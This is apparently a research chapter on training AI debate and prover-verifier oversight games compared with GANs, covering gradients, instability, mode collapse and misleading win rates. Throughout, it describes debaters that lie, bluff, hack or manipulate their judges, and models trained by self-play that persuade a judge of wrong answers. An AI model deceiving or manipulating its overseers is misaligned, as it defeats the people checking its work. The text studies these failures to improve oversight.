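The same method could locate an error in a proof thousands of pages long. Suppose Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute until only one inference remains for the judge to check. Alice cannot move on to another lemma if she loses, because she said this was the *first* mistake.

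Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example. The judge may have to check an inference containing words it doesn't understand, or follow 100 statements when it can keep only three in mind. In theory, a judge who sees only a few statements at a time can still settle such a debate, but people may make more mistakes this way.

In their game, a debater wins by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several other arguments. This keeps debates short, but arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence need an extra rule. Debaters must state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

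An objection that is precise enough for the judge may still teach the proposer very little. When Bob shows that 1,003 is 17 × 59, the judge learns exactly why Alice is wrong, but Alice's update receives only the 0.125 she earned in the earlier example, not the factors. A generator's gradient, by contrast, shows how to change each pixel but gives no reason that a third party could check.

The reward also covers the whole debate, so when Kenton and colleagues let Alice write a rebuttal, her solution and rebuttal received the same reward. Training could therefore make Alice less likely to produce a correct solution because a poor rebuttal had lost the debate.

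Irving and colleagues considered using a different pair of debaters at each step and rewarding each pair separately. A debater would then have no reason to defend a lie told at an earlier step. But the judge would have to evaluate individual statements in the middle of a debate, which can be much harder than deciding who won. In Go, for example, an amateur can see who won a game without knowing which moves were mistakes.

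### Shared weights and shared thoughts

Debaters may have no gradient through each other's statements and still be more closely connected than the two networks in a GAN. A generator and a discriminator usually have separate weights. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Alice and Bob used the same weights, so a training step combined what they had learned in both roles:

θ ← θ + α(g_A + g_B)

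g_A is the policy gradient from the games that trained Alice, and g_B is the one from the games that trained Bob. If Bob's updates make the model better at factoring numbers, Alice may improve too, although she never receives the factors as feedback. The two roles can also interfere with each other's learning. Kenton and colleagues listed this as a cost of shared weights, but separate weights would have doubled the memory needed.

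Irving and colleagues proposed a closer connection, in which each debater can see the other's activations from earlier steps. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text. Without them, debaters are like chess players, who see the whole board but not each other's thoughts. Sharing activations would give the debaters this missing information and make them something like one agent playing against itself.

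This would make deliberate lies easy to discover. If Alice works out that 1,003 is 17 × 59 and still claims that it is prime, Bob could find the factors in her activations and show them to the judge. Proving a lie can be harder than discovering it, because the judge doesn't see the activations. If Alice is bluffing about a number whose factors she doesn't know, Bob may see that she is unsure but still have no factor to show. For the same reason, shared activations would not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither debater knows where the flaw is.

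Irving and colleagues added the condition that training must treat the shared activations as constants. Bob can read Alice's activations, so his reply can depend on them. If the program backpropagated through Bob's network, it could compute how a small change in those activations would affect his reply. Alice's update could then adjust her activations to make Bob argue badly, much as a generator adjusts its pixels to raise the discriminator's score. When the program treats the activations as constants, Bob can still read them, but no gradient flows through him to Alice.

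This blocks only the direct route. If some of Alice's thoughts happen to confuse Bob and she wins more often when she has them, her ordinary policy gradient can still reinforce the behaviour that produces them, though only through trial and error. Kenton and colleagues avoided the issue by keeping each player's reasoning private, but Bob then had to find Alice's mistakes from her written solution alone.

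### Text GANs and differentiable provers

Debaters usually receive a score instead of a gradient because they write text, and text GANs had the same difficulty. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explained that a small change makes sense for a pixel but not for a word. A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51, but no word in the dictionary is 0.01 away from "seven". The discriminator's derivatives therefore don't show which word the generator should choose.

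SeqGAN treats the generator as a reinforcement learner that chooses one word, or other token, at a time. The discriminator can score only a complete sequence, so the program estimates the value of an unfinished one as follows:

1. The generator writes the sequence up to and including the word in question.
2. The program completes the sequence N times at random, normally using the generator itself.
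3. The discriminator scores each completed version.
4. The average of these scores becomes the reward for that word.

If three completions score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the word's score is their average, 0.4. Each word therefore has its own score, whereas a debater's statement is scored only as a whole. Scoring each word requires many more scorings. A 20-word sentence needs 305, with 16 completions for each of its 19 unfinished parts and one scoring of the full sentence.

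The discriminator still learns from equal numbers of real and generated sequences, as in other GANs. Yu and colleagues trained the generator to predict real sequences before starting adversarial training. SeqGAN did better than the methods they compared it with on artificial sequences, poems, speeches and music.

*ReGAN* (2018) also used the discriminator's output as a reward and explored other ways of estimating the gradient for text. The survey *Neural Text Generation* (2018) describes SeqGAN as using a policy gradient to optimise the original GAN objective. Without derivatives from the discriminator, the generator learns differently, but it is still trained to match the data, including any errors that are common in it.

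Conversely, an oversight game can give one player access to the other's gradients, as in the prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues. In the task with coloured plus signs, the prover's message was a list of 32 real numbers. The verifier's derivatives showed how to change each number to make a "yes" more likely, as a discriminator's derivatives do for pixels.

Their smaller task used 16 discrete symbols. Discrete messages rule out an exact gradient, but the prover still received an approximate one. The program sent one symbol forward through the verifier, then calculated the gradient as if the choice had been a smooth mixture of all 16, which has derivatives.

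Like the substitute loss for GANs, the prover's loss has a slope that doesn't vanish when the verifier rejects a message. But the prover's gradient can still be zero if small changes to the message don't affect the verifier's raw score for "yes". Arjovsky and Bottou found the same kind of flatness in near-perfect discriminators.

The table shows how the games combine these features.

| Game | What the trained player learns from the scorer | Does the scorer learn? | Can an opponent reply before the verdict? |
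|---|---|---|---|
| GAN for images | A derivative for each pixel | Yes | No |
| SeqGAN | An estimated score for each word | Yes | No |
| Prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues | A derivative for each number in the message, or an approximation for symbols | Yes | No |
| Debate of Kenton and colleagues | One score per debate | No | Yes |

Debate lacks a gradient mainly because it uses text. SeqGAN, a GAN that generates text, also has no gradient through its samples, while the game of Anil and colleagues has one even though its purpose is oversight. Oversight does add one obstacle, because nobody can backpropagate through a human judge, but a reward predictor trained to imitate that judge would be differentiable.

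The rules of debate let a debater reply to its opponent before the verdict. An ordinary GAN has no such reply, and other oversight games may lack it too, as the single-message game of Anil and colleagues does.

### Why a judge without gradients can still be hacked

Hiding a judge's gradients makes its errors harder to find but doesn't remove them. An argument that fools the judge earns the same reward whether training found it by following a gradient or by trying many arguments. Kenton and colleagues' judge passed no gradients to the debaters, but Alice still learned to hack it when there was no critic. In the earlier experiment with handwritten digits, the players found successful lies by searching through possible moves, with only the judge's scores to guide them.

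This can take very little feedback. In the earlier example of a model that can bluff, the judge accepted 80% of bluffs and 65% of careful answers. With one vote per answer, a sample of roughly 70 of each would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. Training runs use far more answers. A trick that works on every subject is also reinforced on every question, so the small amount of information in each verdict adds up quickly.

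Gradients make some attacks easier. Arjovsky and Bottou warned that if only the discriminator's inputs contain noise, the generator can follow the gradient to meaningless samples that score well. They recommended passing the generator's gradient through noisy samples too, so that the discriminator learns about the region where the generator is searching.

A verifier can withstand attacks that use its gradients. When Anil and colleagues froze their verifiers and used the verifiers' gradients to optimise messages against them, precision stayed at 99% or above. However, the tasks were simple, and for the plus-sign task the researchers reported the version of the verifier that had done best against such attacks. They also noted that their optimiser might have missed convincing false proofs. Even so, the result suggests that what a verifier has learned to check matters more than whether an attacker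 has access to its gradients.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the exploitation of judges as an open challenge for debate training and proposes protocols with several judges. This could help if the judges make different mistakes, but if they all favour confident language, for example, an argument that exploits this will persuade every judge.

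Irving and colleagues also considered an AI system that manipulates a human judge into doing something dangerous. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to achieve this, so limiting the length of statements would force the attacker to spread the attempt over several turns, giving the opponent a chance to expose it. This protection depends on the opponent recognising the attempt and the judge believing the warning.

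## Instability, imbalance and collapse in adversarial training

When a single network trains on a fixed loss, small enough steps down the gradient lower that loss. This isn't guaranteed when two networks train against each other, because each network's step changes the other's loss. Both can follow their gradients exactly and still end up further from the equilibrium than they started.

### Two players who circle the equilibrium

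In the simplest example, each player controls one number. One player chooses x and tries to make V = xy small, while the other chooses y and tries to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of h, a simultaneous gradient update is:

x ← x − hy

y ← y + hx

The squares of the two new values add up to (1 + h²)(x² + y²), because the terms −2hxy and 2hxy cancel. Each update therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + h²), wherever the players are. With h = 0.1, 100 updates from (1, 0) increase the distance from 1 to 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

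| Updates | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

After 16 updates, x is almost at its equilibrium value, but y is now far from its own and pushes x past equilibrium. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. With h = 0.01, the players need about ten times as many updates to circle equally far, and their distance from equilibrium grows by about 5%. If the players update alternately, as in ordinary GAN training, the drift disappears. With h = 0.1, the distance then stays between about 0.98 and 1.03, so the players circle indefinitely without getting closer to equilibrium.

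### The Dirac-GAN and its remedies

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same motion in a GAN with only two weights, called the Dirac-GAN. Every real example is the number 0. The generator always outputs its single weight θ, and the discriminator gives a sample x the score ψx, where ψ is its single weight and a high score marks the sample as generated.

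If θ is positive, the discriminator raises ψ and the generator lowers θ. When θ reaches 0, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest, so the generator overshoots and the process repeats on the other side. If the players compete over the score, this is exactly the game V = xy. The original GAN loss is flatter near the equilibrium, so the distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.13 over 100 simultaneous updates with h = 0.1, compared with 1.64 for V = xy.

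When θ is 0, the generator's output is perfect and every value of ψ gives the discriminator the same payoff. The discriminator therefore keeps whatever slope it has instead of settling at the equilibrium, and that slope pushes the generator away again. Mescheder and colleagues argued that this also happens with images, because real images lie close to a thin surface in the space of all possible images. A discriminator can keep a slope that points off this surface even when the generator matches the data.

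One remedy is a gradient penalty, which raises the discriminator's loss when its slope is steep near real or generated samples. In the two-number game, it changes the second update to y ← y + h(x − γy), where γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1 and h = 0.1, the players are less than 0.01 from the equilibrium after 100 updates. Adding noise to the samples also made the Dirac-GAN converge. The Wasserstein GAN, which limits the discriminator's slope, did not converge with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. The discriminator's best slope switches from one extreme to the other when θ changes sign, and a few updates are not enough to make that change.

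For more general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved that gradient penalties make training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the generator can match the data. GANs trained without the penalties on 1,000 categories of photographs and on high-resolution celebrity faces soon produced only a few kinds of image, while one of the penalties kept training stable. Convergence is not essential for good results, however, since a version of the Wasserstein GAN that fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN has worked well on real images.

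An earlier remedy lets the discriminator learn faster than the generator. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives each network its own learning rate and proves that training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain from a small change. The proof requires the generator's rate to shrink relative to the discriminator's. For example, if the generator's rate at step n is 1/n and the discriminator's is 1/n^0.75, the generator's rate is a tenth of the discriminator's by step 10,000.

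The proof also assumes that the discriminator would settle if the generator stopped changing, and that the point where it settles moves smoothly with the generator. The Dirac-GAN violates this assumption, and separate learning rates did not make it converge, though they did improve results for several GANs on images and text. Heusel and colleagues had to find suitable rates by experiment, because they could not tell from a learning rate how much one network would disturb the other.

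### How debaters could forget to expose lies

Irving and colleagues worried that debate training could also cycle. Both debaters would learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither lied, they would forget how to expose lies. One of them would then go back to lying and win for a while.

This cycle works differently from the rotation in V = xy. In the simple model of debate from earlier, training leads straight to honesty as long as p, a truthful debater's chance of beating a liar, stays above one half. Lying can return only if p falls below that level. Suppose p is 0.9 when the debaters first become honest, and each training step without lies reduces it by 2% of its current value. After 30 steps p is about 0.49, so a liar is slightly more likely than not to beat a truthful debater.

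Debate training has a weakness similar to the Dirac-GAN's. When every debater is honest, a debater that can expose lies earns no more than one that can't, so the reward doesn't help preserve that skill.

How quickly debaters forget probably depends on the task. In the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at peak accuracy, so Bob kept getting practice on real mistakes. The researchers saw no clear cycling, but they compared only versions from nearby points in training. As Alice improves, Bob gets less practice, and honest mistakes may not prepare him for a deliberate lie with a carefully hidden flaw.

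Irving and colleagues distinguished two ways training could be safe. The debaters might stay honest throughout, or debate might work well enough to correct even a sudden, large return to lying. If safety depends only on the debaters staying honest, a large disturbance could make training unsafe. The convergence proof for gradient penalties is similarly limited because it applies only near the equilibrium.

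### Practice against past opponents

A common remedy for such cycles is to train against a pool of opponents saved from different stages of training. A debater that still faces earlier dishonest opponents has to remember how to refute them. Irving and colleagues noted that this sometimes works, but is not guaranteed to and is not always necessary. For example, the first version of the Go program AlphaGo used an opponent pool, but later versions did not.

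The prover–verifier training of Kirchner and colleagues already does something similar by keeping deceptive solutions from earlier rounds in the verifier's training data. But that method relies on known answers, so it could not be applied directly to debate on questions whose answers are unknown.

Game theory gives some support for learning from the whole history of play. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each choose the best reply to the other's last move can cycle forever. If each instead replies to all the other's past moves, with some random noise, their average play approaches the equilibrium, in which all three moves are equally likely.

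*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to games in which the possible moves are sentences. It measures regret, which is how much more a player would have scored by using the best single strategy from the start. With N possible moves and T rounds, a known method keeps average regret per round to roughly √(ln N / T), up to a constant factor. If a statement contains 1,000 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and reducing average regret to 0.1 takes about 69,000 rounds, ignoring the constant. The method needs a way to find the best reply to any history with noise added, which a language model can only approximate.

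The guarantee also applies to the average of the strategies played, not to the final one. In the two-number game, the average of the first 63 positions is about 0.06 from the equilibrium, but by then the players themselves are 1.37 away from it. Developers normally deploy one model from late in training, which could be at any point in the cycle.

Chen and colleagues tested whether noise improves debates between copies of GPT-3.5, using 100 reading questions. They added random errors to the scores the debaters saw between rounds, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both. With both, the judge chose the right answer significantly more often than without noise (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). This evidence is weak because they compared three noisy versions with the control, and one could have passed such a test by chance. They also did not train the models, so they could not test whether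 noise prevents cycles in training.

### A prover–estimator debate that did not learn

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover–estimator debate, in which the estimator estimates the probability that each of the prover's subclaims is true. They concluded that good incentives at equilibrium do not guarantee behaviour that gradient training can learn.

The prover and the estimator both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters, but had separate weights. They debated whether a given answer to a question about a long text was correct. At the end of each debate, a stronger commercial model checked the last claim several times and decided by majority vote.

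Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question in each batch. After every iteration, the estimator was trained to reduce its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its probability and y is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. A perfect estimator scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover was updated by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration. It was rewarded for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct final answers.

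Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the prover's KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how much its behaviour had changed, remained almost flat. In a sample debate from a run with three-billion-parameter models, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed close to 50% even though it could read the text.

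The abstract describes agents that converge to "degenerate strategies that exploit estimator weaknesses" or to uninformative equilibria. The flat divergence makes the first description doubtful, because a prover that has hardly changed cannot have learned to exploit much. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so at most 20 times in a run of 100. Guan and Hou thought a frozen prover would probably have behaved similarly. The near-50% estimates do look uninformative, but a model that has not learned the task would also produce them.

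Guan and Hou argued that the failure was structural and not merely a result of small models, since runs with three and eight billion parameters also produced noisy Brier scores and rewards near zero. But the largest run lasted only 120 iterations, and they listed model size, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts from the checking model among the limitations. They also did not test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

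The trained game also differed from the one in the theory. In the original protocol, the estimator's payoff is always the negative of the prover's, but here the estimator learned from the checking model's labels for the subclaims. The theoretical guarantee does not cover the equilibria of this changed game, so a failure to learn the game is little evidence about the guarantee.

The experiment shows that incentives that are right in theory are not enough. If the prover cannot write coherent subclaims and the checking model's verdicts are noisy, neither player gets a useful training signal. The experiment does not rule out learning from debate through gradient training, since the larger models of Kenton and colleagues learned from a simpler form of debate. For future attempts, Guan and Hou suggested training the estimator alone first, then updating it many times for each update of a slower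 prover. GAN researchers use much the same schedule for a discriminator and generator.

### When one player overpowers the other

GAN training can suffer when either network gets too far ahead of the other. A nearly perfect discriminator can leave the generator without a usable gradient. Heusel and colleagues argued that a generator that learns too fast also harms training, because it keeps driving the discriminator into new regions without using what the discriminator has learned.

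In debate, a one-sided result is not necessarily a problem. If one debater is right on 75% of questions, a perfect judge would give that debater 75% of the wins. If a developer adjusted the rules until each side won half the debates, at least a quarter of the verdicts would be wrong.

Imbalance is harmful in debate when one side can win regardless of the truth, as Bob did before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of his critiques. The win rate alone doesn't distinguish this from Bob winning because Alice's answers are wrong.

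Separate learning rates could carry over to oversight, but their effect depends on what the faster player learns from. In the small prover–verifier game of Anil and colleagues, the players reach a reliable protocol when the verifier learns much faster than the prover, but that verifier learns from correct answers. A debate critic learns from the verdicts of a judge that can be wrong, so a faster critic might learn to exploit the judge's errors sooner. When one model plays both roles, the roles share a learning rate, though the training program could weight one role's gradient more heavily.

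### Mode collapse in answers and critiques

In mode collapse, a GAN trained on handwritten digits might produce only convincing 1s. The discriminator then learns that a 1 is probably generated, so the generator might switch to 7s. This cycle can continue without the generator ever learning to produce all ten digits. Heusel and colleagues argued that Adam, a widely used training algorithm that averages past gradients, makes it harder for the discriminator to push the generator into such a narrow range of outputs.

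When a question has one right answer, this lack of variety is desirable. A proposer asked for the prime factors of 1,003 should always answer 17 and 59, and it can use the same method each time if that method works.

Collapse does more damage when a task has many good answers or when the model has not yet found a solution. The run by Bou and colleagues, which ended in abstracts about microplastics and oysters, is an example of the first case. On a hard problem, a proposer that always tries the same failed method gets the same low reward every time, so training has no better attempt to reinforce.

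A critic that looks for only one kind of mistake is a particular problem for oversight. Suppose that 60 of a proposer's 100 mistakes are arithmetic errors and 40 are unjustified assumptions. The critic checks only arithmetic and finds 90% of those errors, so it catches 54 of the 100 mistakes. The proposer then learns to make only six arithmetic errors, but it still makes 40 unjustified assumptions, which the critic doesn't penalize. The proposer now makes fewer mistakes, but the critic catches only about five of the remaining 46, or 12%, because most of them are unjustified assumptions.

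Developers can detect this kind of collapse in a GAN by comparing its output with the data, since a count of the generated digits would show that nine are missing. A critic's objections are harder to check this way, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an answer to a hard question can be wrong. Developers could check whether a critic repeats the same few objections, but a varied set could still leave out the one that matters.

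A pool of past critics could help only if earlier versions checked for different flaws, since critics that all checked for the same flaws would also miss the same ones.

### Losses and win rates that hide failure

A GAN's loss is a poor measure of sample quality, because the discriminator that determines the loss keeps changing. Suppose a generator's samples improve and the discriminator's output on them, D, rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With the loss −log D, the generator's loss falls from 1.20 to 0.51. If the discriminator then improves and gives the same samples 0.2, the loss rises to 1.61, which is higher than at the start even though the samples are better.

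GAN researchers therefore need a measure that is independent of the two competing networks. Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which feeds real and generated images to a separate image-recognition network and compares the statistics of its responses. In their tests, the distance rose as they added more noise, blur and other damage to images.

Debate win rates are just as hard to interpret. A rising win rate can mean better answers or better persuasion. Irving and colleagues suggested that win rates could serve as a warning in one case, when a debater learning to manipulate the judge starts to win every time it speaks first. But a debater that had become much better at the task might produce the same pattern.

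In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models by self-play on grade-school mathematics, using a judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. At least 74% of the final answers were therefore wrong but accepted. The experiment did not test whether a critic could correct the judge, so it does not show that debate would have failed in the same way.

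Zhou detected the problem with a hidden check against known answers, which served the same purpose as FID does for GANs. Developers could similarly add questions with known answers to debate training and use them only for evaluation. With 200 such questions, a measured accuracy of 20% would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points, small enough to show that an acceptance rate of 94% was misleading.

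The outside measure must not share the judge's errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, models that had learned to fool their judges also scored well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that uses another AI model as the judge. A second AI judge can therefore appear to confirm progress when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Using known answers avoids this problem, but they exist only for questions that someone can already settle. A debater might be accurate on those and still mislead the judge on harder ones. FID measures success more directly, because a GAN's goal is to match its data and researchers can compare its output with real examples.
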